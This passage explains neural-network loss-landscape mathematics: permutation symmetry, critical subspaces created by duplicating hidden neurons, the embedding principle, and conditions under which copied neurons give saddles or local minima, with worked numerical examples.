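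When k neurons are identical, every curvature across the subspace appears k − 1 times, because pulling any one neuron away from the others costs the same. A negative curvature then provides at least k − 1 independent directions of descent. A polynomial that Arjevani uses to illustrate permutation symmetry shows this in three variables:

q = v₁v₂ + v₁v₃ + v₂v₃.

The function v₁v₂ + v₂v₃ + v₁v₃ equals 3t² on the line v₁ = v₂ = v₃ = t, so its minimum along that line is at t = 0. Its Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. The eigenvalues are 2 along the line and −1 in the two directions perpendicular to it, so the origin is a saddle.

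### The two-variable loss

The split can be worked out in full for the two-variable loss from Şimşek and colleagues in the first section:

L = log(½((w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁w₂ − 2)²) + 1).

Write P for the part with the factor ½, so that L = log(P + 1). The logarithm only rescales heights, so L and P have the same critical points. With w₁ = s + d and w₂ = s − d, the sum is 2s and the product is s² − d², which gives

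P = ½((2s − 3)² + (s² − d² − 2)²).

The variable d appears only as d², as the symmetry requires. The derivative with respect to d is −2d(s² − d² − 2), which is zero when d = 0 or s² − d² = 2.

- If s² − d² = 2, the derivative with respect to s vanishes only at s = 3/2, which gives d = ±½. These are the minima (2, 1) and (1, 2), with zero loss.
- If d = 0, the derivative with respect to s is 2s³ − 6, so s is the cube root of 3, about 1.44.

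The function has no other critical points. At the symmetric critical point, the second derivatives of P are 6s² ≈ 12.5 for s and −2(s² − 2) ≈ −0.16 for d. To get the curvatures of L per unit distance, we divide these by 2, because a unit change in s or d moves the point (w₁, w₂) by √2, and by P + 1 ≈ 1.01. This gives 6.18 along the line w₁ = w₂ and −0.079 perpendicular to it. The loss at this point is about 0.0098.

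The sign is negative because the product of the weights at the symmetric point, 1.44² ≈ 2.08, slightly exceeds its target of 2. Moving the weights apart while keeping their sum constant reduces the product toward that target.

Changing the targets changes the kind of critical point. Let the target sum be A instead of 3, and the target product be B instead of 2. The critical points on the line solve s³ + (2 − B)s = A, and the curvature across the line has the same sign as B − s². The table gives results for three pairs of targets. Şimşek and colleagues plot the loss for the first and last pairs.

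| Target sum A | Target product B | w₁ = w₂ | Curvature along the line | Curvature across the line | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.44 | 6.18 | −0.079 | Saddle |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Global minimum |
| 25 | 100 | 10.02 | 15.2 | −0.037 | Saddle |
| 25 | 100 | −0.26 | −0.018 | 0.019 | Saddle |
| 25 | 100 | −9.77 | 0.19 | 0.0045 | Local minimum |

With B = 2, the symmetric point changes from a saddle to a minimum at A = 2√2, or about 2.83. As A falls from 3 to this value, the two minima move towards each other and merge with the saddle at (√2, √2). Just below A = 2√2, no two real numbers have sum A and product B, and the symmetric point gives the lowest loss.

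For A = 25 and B = 100, the line holds three critical points, two saddles and a local minimum. One saddle is a minimum along the line and a maximum across it, and the other is a maximum along the line and a minimum across it. The local minimum, at −9.77, has a loss of about 6.9, so it is not a global minimum, since the loss is zero at (20, 5) and (5, 20). All three points have the same symmetry, so symmetry can't distinguish the saddles from the minimum.

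### Gradient flow and the fixed subspace

At any point in a fixed subspace, the gradient lies in that subspace, so gradient flow that starts there stays there. In the original example, flow from (0, 0) moves along the line w₁ = w₂ and stops at the saddle. Flow from (0, 0.001), just off the line, ends at the minimum (1, 2).

Şimşek and colleagues also prove that gradient flow starting outside the subspaces with identical neurons never enters one in finite time. At every point in such a subspace, the gradient lies in the subspace, so gradient flow run backwards from that point stays there. Only one trajectory passes through each point, so any trajectory that reaches the subspace must have been in it from the start.

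That last step requires more than the continuous gradient that Şimşek and colleagues assume. For example, the function ⅔|d|^(3/2) is even and has a continuous gradient, but gradient flow from d = 1 reaches d = 0 at time 2. The proof works if the gradient is Lipschitz within each bounded region, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Networks with tanh activations and squared-error loss satisfy this condition.

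Gradient flow can still approach a fixed subspace as time goes to infinity. With A = 1 and B = 2, every trajectory converges to (1, 1), which is on the line. Gradient descent with finite steps can also land exactly on a fixed subspace. For the loss ½d², a step of size 1 takes any d to 0.

When each neuron has a single weight, as in the two-variable example, the fixed subspace cuts weight space in two. Flow cannot cross it, so flow that starts on one side can reach only the critical points on that side or on the subspace itself. Real neurons have at least one incoming and one outgoing weight, so this restriction does not apply to them. In the nine-weight network, making two neurons identical imposes three conditions, which leaves a six-dimensional subspace, and this has too few dimensions to divide the nine-dimensional weight space.

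### Sets that no dataset can make training leave

Gradient flow that starts in a fixed subspace stays there, whatever the training data. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, asked whether anything besides symmetry can confine gradient flow in this way. They define a structural invariant manifold as a smooth set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once inside, for any dataset and any loss function.

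The loss gradient on a single training example x is a multiple of the gradient of the network's output at x with respect to the weights. So if training stays within a set of weights whatever the data, moving along any of these output gradients must also stay within it. A larger dataset only adds these gradients together, so it cannot move the weights out of the set either. Each of the smallest structural invariant manifolds consists of all the weights reachable from one starting point by following output gradients, forwards or backwards, for one input after another. If a model is linear in its weights and its features are linearly independent, the only such set is the whole weight space.

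For two-layer networks, Zhao, Luo and Zhang prove that these smallest sets are exactly the classes of weight settings with the same stabilizer. Their theorem covers activations such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and tanh. A sigmoid network with three neurons, two inputs and one output has five classes:

- one of dimension nine, where all three neurons differ
- three of dimension six, where one pair is identical
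- one of dimension three, where all three are identical

Any further obstacle to training in such a network must come from the particular data or loss. For tanh, sign flips add sets where a neuron has all-zero weights or where two neurons have opposite weights. The theorem does not cover ReLU or linear networks, where conserved quantities such as |w|² − a² also confine gradient flow to curved sets. Gradient descent with finite steps drifts off those curved sets, but it stays on any flat set it starts on, such as the subspace of identical neurons.

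Zhao, Luo and Zhang tested this on a network with 100 hidden neurons, two of which started out identical. They trained it for 2,000 steps, using a fresh random input and target at each step, and repeated the run with three loss functions. The distance between the two neurons stayed below 10⁻⁵⁰ throughout.

They also give a symmetry that does not confine gradient flow to the points it leaves unchanged. The model f(x) = (θ₁ − θ₂)x does not change under (θ₁, θ₂) → (θ₁ + θ₂, 2θ₂), which fixes the line θ₂ = 0. With squared error on the single example x = 1, y = 1, gradient flow from the origin immediately leaves this line and ends at (½, −½). The transformation does not preserve lengths, so the gradient at a point on the line need not lie along it.

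Random initialization almost never gives two neurons exactly the same weights, so in practice the behavior near a fixed subspace matters more than the behavior on it. In a second experiment, Zhao, Luo and Zhang trained a network of two neurons on four examples generated by a single neuron. When the two neurons started 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵ apart, they stayed close together for much of training. The final test loss was very low for starting distances of 0 and 10⁻⁵, although the network had six weights and only four training examples. This setup favors the symmetric subspace, because one neuron is enough to represent the target.

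### Existence and type

Symmetric criticality does not guarantee that the restricted loss has a critical point. The function log(1 + e^−(w₁+w₂)) is unchanged when w₁ and w₂ are swapped, but it keeps falling as both weights increase along the line w₁ = w₂, and it has no critical point anywhere. Cross-entropy loss behaves similarly when a network can classify every training example correctly, since it then approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. If the fixed subspace is a single point, however, that point is always critical, because the subspace contains no directions along which the loss could have a slope. In a linear network where every weight matrix adjoins a hidden layer, the origin is such a point, because it is the only setting that all rotations of the hidden layers leave unchanged.

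If the loss is strictly convex, a critical point cannot be a saddle, because the function has at most one critical point and that point is the global minimum. *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models* (2019) notes that every critical point must then be fully symmetric. A symmetry maps critical points to critical points, so it must map the only one to itself.

Without convexity, a symmetric critical point can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. The same paper describes a function of d variables, unchanged by reordering the variables or flipping their signs, with 3ᵈ critical points of differing symmetry. The sum of ¼x⁴ − ½x² over the variables is one such function, because each coordinate of a critical point must be −1, 0 or 1. With two variables, it has nine critical points. The origin, which every transformation leaves unchanged, is a local maximum. The four points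 with one zero coordinate are saddles, and flipping the sign of that coordinate leaves each unchanged. The four points with no zero coordinate are minima, and each also has a symmetry. For example, swapping the variables leaves (1, 1) unchanged.

Arjevani (2024) proves in *Symmetry & Critical Points* that the critical points adjacent to a symmetric one generically break its symmetry. The original two-variable loss fits this result because its symmetric saddle lies between two minima, each with unequal weights.

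In a neural network, whether the loss curves up or down in directions that lead out of the subspace depends on the data and on how the two identical neurons' weights fit them. Weight decay adds positive curvature in every direction, so it can turn a symmetric saddle into a minimum.

Constraints on the weights can also turn a harmless fixed subspace into a barrier. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (Xie and Smidt, 2025) studies equivariant networks, whose weights are constrained so that the output transforms in step with the input. The constrained weights form a subspace of an ordinary network's weight space. The intersection of this subspace with the set of weights that have identical neurons can have just one dimension fewer than the subspace itself. It then divides the subspace into two parts, and gradient flow cannot cross between them.

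Xie and Smidt prove that if the constrained network has a minimum off the dividing set, it must have a second one, assuming that the loss rises far from the origin and that no critical point has a zero Hessian eigenvalue. In an ordinary network, exchanging the neurons maps one side of the dividing set onto the other, so the second minimum would be just as good. In the constrained network, the exchange can violate the constraints, and the second minimum can then be worse than the first. Xie and Smidt found such worse minima in experiments where one equivariant network learned to imitate another, and removing the constraints sometimes let training escape these minima.

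## How duplicating a hidden neuron creates critical points

Symmetric criticality is useful only where the loss restricted to a fixed subspace has a critical point, and narrower networks provide such points. Any critical point of a network with r hidden neurons gives critical points of the network with r + 1 hidden neurons, usually a line of them. Copying one hidden neuron and dividing its outgoing weight between the two copies in varying proportions produces this line.

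### Copying a neuron and splitting its output

Start with a two-layer network with one output, at a critical point of its loss. Let e(x) be the derivative of the cost with respect to the prediction on example x. For half the squared error, e(x) is the error f(x) − y. Angle brackets denote the average over the training examples. The gradient for neuron i then has two parts:

∂L/∂aᵢ = ⟨e(x) σ(wᵢ·x)⟩

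∂L/∂wᵢ = aᵢ ⟨e(x) σ′(wᵢ·x) x⟩

At a critical point both are zero for every neuron. Now pick one neuron, with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a. Add a second neuron with the same incoming weights, and give the two copies outgoing weights βa and (1 − β)a, where β is any real number. Together they contribute

βa σ(w·x) + (1 − β)a σ(w·x) = a σ(w·x),

which is what the single neuron contributed. The function is therefore the same for every input, and so is e(x). That leaves the gradient of the wider network:

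- For the neurons that were not copied, the formulas and all the quantities in them are unchanged, so the gradient is still zero.
- For the outgoing weight of either copy, the derivative is ⟨e(x) σ(w·x)⟩, the same as for the original neuron, which was zero.
- For the incoming weights of the copies, the derivatives are β and 1 − β times the original neuron's derivative, which was also zero.

Every component of the new gradient is an old component multiplied by 1, β or 1 − β, so the new point is critical for every β. If a is not zero, varying β traces out a straight line of critical points. The line's direction is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero, as is the tangent to a symmetry curve at a critical point.

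Fukumizu and Amari (1999) first described this line in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*. Their result does not depend on the loss function or the data. They worked with tanh networks with one output, but the argument above works for any differentiable activation.

A small example uses the activation σ(z) = 2ᶻ, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The network has one neuron, f(x) = a · 2^(wx), and the training inputs 0, 1 and 2 have targets 0, 12 and 15. At a = 4 and w = 1 the predictions are 4, 8 and 16, so the errors are 4, −4 and 1. Take as the loss half the squared error, summed over the three examples. Its derivative with respect to a is

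4·1 − 4·2 + 1·4 = 0,

and its derivative with respect to w is 4 ln 2 times

4·0·1 − 4·1·2 + 1·2·4 = 0.

The one-neuron network has a critical point at w = 1, a = 4, with a loss of 16.5. In the network with two neurons, every setting with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and a₁ + a₂ = 4 is also critical and has the same loss. For example, the outgoing weights can be (2, 2), (1, 3) or (10, −6).

### Why permutation does not produce the line

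There are finitely many reorderings, so they can turn one critical point into several separate ones but never into a line. Exchanging the two copies replaces β with 1 − β, which flips the line about its midpoint. The copies have the same incoming weights everywhere on the line, but they have the same outgoing weight only at the midpoint, β = ½. The midpoint is therefore the only point on the line that lies in the fixed subspace of the exchange, and the only one that the symmetry argument of the previous section covers. On that subspace, the wide network with two neurons (w, a/2) has the same loss as the narrow network with one neuron (w, a), so the critical points of the two correspond.

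The rest of the line comes from the freedom to divide an outgoing weight between two neurons that compute the same thing. Moving an amount t of outgoing weight from neuron 2 to neuron 1 changes the output by

t (σ(w₁·x) − σ(w₂·x)),

which is zero for all inputs if w₁ = w₂ but not in general. The shift is therefore not a parameter space symmetry. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, call the reordering of neurons "trivial" in this context. It produces mirror images of a critical point but gives no information about how many zero eigenvalues the Hessian has there.

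Fukumizu and three colleagues later extended this to any number of copies in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019). With k copies, the shares of the outgoing weight must add up to 1, so k − 1 of them are free and the critical points form a subspace of dimension k − 1. For tanh, a copy can also have incoming weights −w if the sign of its outgoing weight is flipped.

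### Neurons with zero outgoing weight

At β = 0 one copy has an outgoing weight of zero, so its incoming weights can take any value w′ without changing the function. Most of these values do not give a critical point, though. The derivative with respect to w′ is zero because it contains the outgoing weight as a factor, but the derivative with respect to the outgoing weight is ⟨e(x) σ(w′·x)⟩, which need not be zero.

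In the example above, this derivative (again summed over the examples) is 4 − 4u + u² = (u − 2)², where u = 2^(w′). It is zero only at w′ = 1, where the idle neuron is a copy of the working one. At w′ = 2 it equals 4, so giving the idle neuron a small negative outgoing weight would lower the loss.

Fukumizu and Amari found an exception for networks with biases. If all the new neuron's incoming weights are zero, it outputs the constant σ(b), where b is its bias. The derivative with respect to its outgoing weight is then σ(b)⟨e(x)⟩. But ⟨e(x)⟩ is also the derivative with respect to the output bias, so it is zero at any critical point. The new point is therefore critical for every b, and varying b gives a second kind of critical line. This construction fails in the example because the network has no output bias and its errors add up to 1 rather than 0.

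Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Principle*, call such a unit a null neuron. They show that the construction works in any hidden layer of a deep network, with the next layer's biases taking the place of the output bias.

Fukumizu and Amari also proved that the points on this second line are always saddles. Changing the incoming weights slightly away from zero keeps the loss the same, but the gradient is generally no longer zero. The loss therefore takes values both above and below its value at the critical point at places arbitrarily close to it.

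These distinctions don't matter at zero loss. Every e(x) is zero, so adding any neuron that does not change the network's function gives another global minimum.

### Networks with several outputs

With M outputs, a neuron's outgoing weight is a vector a with M entries, and e(x) is also a vector. If two copies of the neuron have outgoing vectors p and q with p + q = a, the network's function is unchanged. Since p can be any vector with M entries, these weight settings form an M-dimensional plane on which the loss is constant.

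In their 2019 preprint, Brea and colleagues describe this whole plane as made up of critical points. The loss is indeed constant on the plane, but the claim about critical points is wrong in general. The derivative with respect to the first copy's incoming weights is

⟨(p·e(x)) σ′(w·x) x⟩.

Because the narrow network is at a critical point, this expression is zero when p = a, and therefore also when p = βa. It may be nonzero for other choices of p.

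With the exponential activation and the inputs 0, 1 and 2 again, one neuron with w = 1 and outgoing weights (1, 1) produces 1, 2 and 4 at both outputs. If the targets are −1, 3, 4 for the first output and 3, 1, 4 for the second, the errors are (2, −1, 0) and (−2, 1, 0). The derivative for each outgoing weight is zero, because 2·1 − 1·2 = 0. The derivative for the incoming weight is also zero, because the first output contributes −2 ln 2 and the second contributes 2 ln 2. The point is therefore critical, with a loss of 5.

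If each copy gets (½, ½), the two contributions cancel within each copy, and the wide network is at a critical point. If one copy gets (1, 0) and the other gets (0, 1), the contributions don't cancel, and the derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are about −1.39 and 1.39, although the function and the loss are the same. Moving w₁ to 1.02 and w₂ to 0.98 lowers the loss to about 4.958.

Fukumizu and Amari noted in their conclusion that, with several outputs, the critical line lies inside a larger space of equal-loss points that are not critical in general. In their 2021 paper, Şimşek and colleagues accordingly require each copy's outgoing vector in the critical subspace to be a multiple of the original neuron's. With M outputs, going from r to m neurons then gives a critical subspace of dimension m − r, whereas splitting without this restriction gives an equal-loss plane of dimension M(m −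 r).

The number of guaranteed zero eigenvalues changes in the same way. In the preprint it is at least one for each neuron in the next layer, and in the 2021 paper it is one for each added neuron. The other directions in the plane have zero curvature but are generally not eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. The same is true of the line x = y on the surface z = x² − y².

More of the plane can be critical in special cases. The condition on p is one equation for each incoming weight. A neuron with one incoming weight and three outputs therefore has one equation for three unknowns, which leaves a critical plane instead of a line. Hidden neurons usually have many more incoming weights.

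### Merging, swapping and separating two neurons

Brea and colleagues use duplicated neurons to build a path between two equivalent global minima that differ only in the order of two neurons. The path starts at a minimum where all the neurons are different.

1. Reduce the distance between the incoming weight vectors of the two neurons a little, then run gradient descent on all the other weights with that distance fixed. Repeat until the distance is zero.
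2. Shift outgoing weight from one neuron to the other, keeping the sums constant, until the two are identical. The loss does not change. Brea and colleagues call the resulting setting a permutation point.
3. Exchange the two neurons, which changes nothing because they are identical. Then go back along the same path with their roles reversed.

At the permutation point, both copies of the neuron have outgoing vector a/2, so the point is critical for any number of outputs. It has the same function and loss as a critical point of a network with one fewer neuron.

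The loss can rise all the way along the path to the permutation point, or the path can cross a higher saddle first and then descend to that point. Brea and colleagues also allow that the permutation point could be a local minimum.

They first tried the method on a network with two inputs, five hidden ReLU neurons and one output. A teacher network of this shape labeled 1,000 random inputs, and the student started with the teacher's weights, so its loss was zero. They then reduced the distance between two neurons to a ten-thousandth of its starting value over 200 steps. Merging neurons 1 and 3 led to the same critical point of the four-neuron network, and so the same loss, as merging neurons 3 and 4. Merging neurons 2 and 5 led to a different critical point with a higher loss.

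The second test used networks with two hidden layers of H neurons each, for H = 10, 15, 20 and 25. Brea and colleagues trained six teachers of each size to classify MNIST digits. They removed the softmax and used the teacher's ten raw outputs as regression targets, again starting the student from the teacher's weights. In each of the 24 runs they merged two neurons in the second hidden layer. In most runs the loss rose steadily to the permutation point, which indicates a saddle there, and in a few the path crossed another saddle on the way. The barrier got lower as H grew, and accuracy on the training images fell only slightly.

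The construction suggests that wider networks should have lower barriers, because the height of the permutation point is the increase in loss from doing without one neuron. But Brea and colleagues tested favorable cases, choosing pairs of neurons whose weight vectors already pointed in similar directions, and their widest network had only 25 neurons per hidden layer. Their runs do not show how high the barrier is for a typical pair.

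Once two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights, every ordering of the layer can be reached without any further rise in loss. Shifting all the outgoing weight to one of the two leaves the other idle, so its incoming weights can change freely until they match those of a third neuron. Shifting the third neuron's outgoing weight to the neuron that now matches it leaves the third neuron idle, and its incoming weights can then change in the same way. Repeating these steps produces any permutation. The loss is constant throughout, but most of the points along the way are not critical, because an idle neuron with arbitrary incoming weights usually has a nonzero gradient.

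Şimşek and colleagues apply the same moves at zero loss. A two-layer network with at least one neuron more than the minimal width r* can start with an idle neuron, so it needs no merge that would raise the loss. They prove that all r*! orderings of the smallest zero-loss network then belong to one connected set of global minima. At exactly the minimal width, these minima are separate points, assuming the zero-loss solution is unique up to reordering.

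### The embedding principle

Repeatedly splitting neurons, in any layer, turns a critical point of a narrow network into a critical point of a network of any greater width. Zhang and colleagues state this in their 2021 paper as the embedding principle: the loss landscape of a network "contains" all the critical points of all narrower networks, meaning networks of the same depth with no more neurons in any layer. "Contains" means that each critical point of the narrow network has at least one counterpart in the wide one, called an embedded critical point, that computes the same function and therefore has the same loss.

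The theorem holds for fully connected networks of any depth, with any training data and any differentiable loss and activation. It also covers ReLU if one fixes a value for its derivative at zero.

The proof follows the same steps as in the two-layer case. Splitting a neuron leaves the values of all other neurons unchanged, since the copies' outgoing weights add up to the original's. Backpropagation computes an error signal for each neuron, the derivative of the cost with respect to that neuron's output. The copies' error signals are β and 1 − β times the original's. Since both copies have the original's incoming weights, the signals they pass to earlier layers add up to the original signal. The gradient of a weight is an average of products of the value at one end and the signal at the other, so every component is again a component of the original network's gradient times 1, β or 1 − β.

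If no weight matrix of the narrow network is zero, adding K neurons in this way turns the critical point into a critical subspace of dimension K. Zhang and colleagues checked the resulting zero eigenvalues on a one-dimensional fitting task and on the Iris data, a small set of flower measurements. They embedded a critical point of a network with two hidden neurons in networks with three and four, and each added neuron gave the Hessian one more zero eigenvalue. These zeros can appear even when the network has no more weights than training examples, unlike the flat directions that exist because a large network can fit a small dataset in many ways.

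For one small problem, Zhang and colleagues also tried to list the critical points that training comes near. They trained tanh networks with one, two and three hidden neurons on the same data, 200 times each, and collected the settings where the gradient was below 10⁻¹⁰. Apart from the function that is zero everywhere, they found four distinct kinds. One came from the one-neuron network, two came from the two-neuron network, and one needed all three neurons. Once embedded in the three-neuron network, the critical point from one neuron had two zero eigenvalues, those from two neurons had one each, and the point that needed all three had none. The list may be incomplete, because this method can miss critical points that training rarely approaches.

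In deeper networks the embedded critical points fill more than K dimensions. In the 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues estimate the dimension by multiplying the numbers of neurons added to each pair of neighboring hidden layers, summing these products, and adding K. With one extra neuron in each of two hidden layers, this gives 2 + 1 = 3. The extra dimension exists because two copies in the upper layer can weight the two copies in the lower layer in different proportions. The point stays critical if the average of these proportions, weighted by the upper copies' own shares, equals the proportion that the other neurons use. The resulting sets of critical points are generally curved.

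The principle applies only if the narrow network has a critical point, and with cross-entropy loss it may have none at finite weights. Zhang and colleagues expect the embedding to give approximate critical points in that case, but they leave open how to define them. Embedding a critical point preserves the network's function and loss but not necessarily the type of critical point, so a minimum of the narrow network can become a saddle of the wide one.

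## When a duplicated neuron gives a saddle and when a local minimum

When a narrow network is at a local minimum where the loss is above zero and all the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive, duplicating one of its neurons turns that minimum into a line of critical points of the wider network. The loss is constant along the line, so the type of each point depends on how the loss changes when the two copies' incoming weights move apart. For a network with one output, a single matrix determines this.

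### The matrix B

At position β on the line, the copies have outgoing weights βa and (1 − β)a and the same incoming weights w. Move the incoming weights apart, to w + (1 − β)δ and w − βδ. The first-order changes in the two copies' outputs cancel. The second-order changes add up to

½ [β(1 − β)² + (1 − β)β²] aσ″(w·x)(δ·x)² = ½β(1 − β) aσ″(w·x)(δ·x)².

Multiplying this by e(x), the derivative of the cost with respect to the prediction, and averaging over the training examples gives the change in the loss to second order:

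½β(1 − β) δᵀBδ, where B = ⟨e(x) aσ″(w·x) xxᵀ⟩.

Suppose β lies between 0 and 1 and aσ″ is positive at some input, so that the neuron's contribution curves upward there. Moving the copies apart replaces that contribution with an average of the values on either side, which is higher. This increases the error if the prediction was too high and reduces it if the prediction was too low. If β lies outside this interval, one copy subtracts from the output, so the effect reverses.

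A neuron with D incoming weights adds D + 1 directions to weight space. One runs along the line and has zero curvature, and the other D are the components of δ. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* shows that, with one output, the cross terms between these directions and the rest vanish. The wider network's Hessian therefore has the same numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues as the narrow network's Hessian and β(1 − β)B combined. Fukumizu and Amari had already derived the resulting rule for one added neuron.

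| Eigenvalues of B | β between 0 and 1 | β below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Local minima | Strict saddles |
| All negative | Strict saddles | Local minima |
| Some of each sign | Strict saddles | Strict saddles |

The permutation point, at β = ½, is a local minimum if B is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive). If some eigenvalues of B are zero and the others share one sign, second derivatives may not determine whether the duplicated neuron gives a saddle or a local minimum.

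### A local minimum made by copying

In the previous section's example, the activation is 2ᶻ and a single neuron with w = 1 and a = 4 has errors 4, −4 and 1 at the inputs 0, 1 and 2. That point is a strict local minimum of the one-neuron network. Since σ″ = (ln 2)²σ, B is a single number,

4(ln 2)² (4·1·0 − 4·2·1 + 1·4·4) = 32(ln 2)² ≈ 15.4.

It is positive, so the two-neuron network has local minima wherever both outgoing weights are positive and sum to 4. With outgoing weights (2, 2), moving the incoming weights from 1 and 1 to 1.1 and 0.9 raises the loss from 16.5 to about 16.59. With outgoing weights (10, −6), moving the incoming weights from 1 and 1 to 1.03 and 1.05 lowers the loss to about 16.488.

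These local minima have a loss of 16.5, although the network can fit the targets exactly. With outgoing weights 16 and −16 and incoming weights 0 and −2, it computes 16 − 16·4⁻ˣ, which matches the targets 0, 12 and 15. Gradient flow that starts close enough to the segment of local minima still ends on it.

At β = 0 and β = 1, the factor β(1 − β) is zero, so all D curvatures in δ are zero. One copy is idle at these endpoints, and they are also saddles, by the argument that Fukumizu and Amari used for idle neurons with zero incoming weights.

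### Counting the negative eigenvalues

The same calculation covers more than two copies. If p copies have positive shares of the outgoing weight and q have negative shares, the proof in *Semi-flat minima* implies that copying adds

(p − 1) × (negative eigenvalues of B) + q × (positive eigenvalues of B)

negative eigenvalues to the Hessian. Three equal copies, for example, add twice as many as B has. If B is negative definite, the point is a local minimum only when exactly one share is positive.

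This contradicts the claim in Brea and colleagues' 2019 preprint that a permutation point has at most one negative eigenvalue. With two copies at β = ½ and one output, copying adds as many negative eigenvalues as B has, which can be any number from 0 to D. Bringing two neurons together requires each of their D incoming weights to match, which imposes D conditions. The claim would be right if bringing them together imposed only one condition, as fixing the distance between them at a positive value does. A minimum under one constraint has at most one downward direction when the constraint is removed.

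### How often training stops on the line

Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, measured how often gradient flow ends in one of these segments of local minima, which they call plateau saddles. They fitted a function of two inputs using networks with one to five hidden neurons and one output, with 100 to 1,600 random initializations for each size. In networks without biases, 10% to 30% of runs ended with duplicated neurons. Networks of different sizes reached exactly the same loss values because they computed the same functions.

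Adding biases made duplicated neurons almost disappear. A bias counts as an incoming weight from a constant input, so it adds a row and a column to B. The larger matrix can be definite only if the smaller one is and a further condition holds. The experiment used very small networks. Neurons with hundreds of incoming weights need a definite matrix with hundreds of rows, which is a far stronger requirement.

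### Why several outputs produce strict saddles

With M outputs, the outgoing weight a and the error e(x) become vectors. The copies can now exchange outgoing weight in M independent ways. Add a vector p to the first copy's outgoing weights and subtract it from the second's, while moving the incoming weights apart by δ as before. To second order, the loss changes by

pᵀFδ + ½β(1 − β) δᵀBδ, where F = ⟨e(x) σ′(w·x) xᵀ⟩

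and the number a in the formula for B becomes the vector a, multiplied into e(x) by a dot product. There is no term in p alone, because exchanging outgoing weight between identical neurons leaves the function unchanged.

If F is not zero, some choice of p and δ lowers the loss. When δ is chosen so that Fδ is nonzero and p = −sFδ, the first term is −s|Fδ|², and a large enough s makes it outweigh the second term, whatever B is. Scaling p and δ down together keeps the total negative, so the point is a strict saddle at every β. The quadratic expression above shows that a nonzero F is enough, whereas the theorem in *Semi-flat minima* requires either a nonzero F and a definite B, or a B with eigenvalues of both signs.

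F has M rows and D columns. Since the narrow network is at a critical point, the gradient for the copied neuron's incoming weights is zero, which means aᵀF = 0. If there is only one output and a is nonzero, F must therefore be zero. With more outputs, F is zero only if (M − 1)D further numbers are also zero. For ten outputs and 785 incoming weights, that is 7,065 numbers.

In the previous section's example with two outputs, the errors at the two outputs cancel, so a·e(x) is zero for every example, which makes B zero. But F has entries of about −1.39 and 1.39, so two copies with outgoing weights (½, ½) are at a strict saddle.

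The number of negative eigenvalues is at least the rank of F. The condition aᵀF = 0 limits that rank to M − 1, and barring special coincidences, F reaches this limit when there are enough incoming weights and training examples. In a network with ten outputs, such as those Brea and colleagues trained on MNIST, copying a last-layer neuron at a minimum of the narrow network would typically give at least nine negative eigenvalues.

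In deeper networks, the neurons of the next layer act as the outputs. Martinelli and colleagues cite Henning Petzka and Cristian Sminchisescu, who showed that a local minimum is then possible only if B is definite and a second matrix is zero, and argued that both conditions are extremely unlikely to hold together in practice.

At zero loss, B and F are both zero, and every copy is a global minimum, as before.

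### ReLU on a finite dataset

ReLU has no curvature except at its kink, so B is zero if no training input falls on the copied neuron's kink. Only F then determines whether the copy gives a saddle or a local minimum. *Semi-flat minima* proves that copying a neuron still gives a saddle when the network has several outputs and F is nonzero.

If the network has one output, F is also zero, and copying always preserves a local minimum. On the inputs where the copies are active, they contribute (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)·x, where v₁ and v₂ are their outgoing weights. A single neuron with outgoing weight a and incoming weights (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)/a gives the same output. So near the duplicated point, the narrow network can match any output of the wider one on the training data, and the wider network's loss cannot fall below the narrow minimum.

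One way of adding neurons to a ReLU network always preserves a local minimum, however many outputs the network has. *Semi-flat minima* gives the new neuron a bias that makes it inactive on every training input. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the training loss, so the neuron adds only flat directions, one for each of its weights. A smooth activation such as tanh doesn't allow this, because it is zero only at a single point.

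### Widening a network cannot remove downward directions

Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that embedding a critical point in a wider network never lowers the number of positive, zero or negative Hessian eigenvalues, a property they call irreversibility. A strict saddle of a narrow network therefore becomes a strict saddle in every wider one, and an embedded point can be a local minimum only if the original point had no negative eigenvalues.

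The wide network's Hessian H has at least as many negative eigenvalues as the narrow network's. An embedding is a linear map A plus a constant, and it preserves the network's function at all weight settings, so the narrow Hessian is AᵀHA. If the narrow network's loss curves downward along v, the wide network's loss therefore curves downward along Av, and A keeps independent directions independent. The same argument applies to positive eigenvalues.

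Zhang and colleagues then ask which critical points can never become strict saddles, however the network is widened. They split the Hessian into two parts. One comes from the curvature of the cost, and the other, H⁽²⁾, is the average product of the errors and the second derivatives of the network's outputs. They prove that if the Hessian at a critical point has no negative eigenvalues but H⁽²⁾ is not zero, at least one embedding turns the point into a strict saddle.

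In a two-layer network with one output, where every neuron has a nonzero outgoing weight, H⁽²⁾ consists of the neurons' B matrices. Duplicating a neuron gives a strict saddle for β between 0 and 1 if its B has a negative eigenvalue, and for β outside that interval if its B has a positive eigenvalue. Some choice of neuron and β therefore gives a strict saddle unless every B is zero.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why wide networks are easy to train. The theorem guarantees that some embedded copies are strict saddles, but others can remain local minima. In the example with activation 2ᶻ, both kinds lie on the same line, and training can end on the segment of minima.

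### All the critical points that compute one function

Splitting neurons does not produce every critical point at which a wide network computes a narrow network's function. *Geometry of Critical Sets and Existence of Saddle Branches* (Zhang, Zhang and Luo, 2024) classifies all such points for two-layer networks with one output and squared-error loss, provided the activation is analytic (equal to its power series near every point) and not a polynomial.

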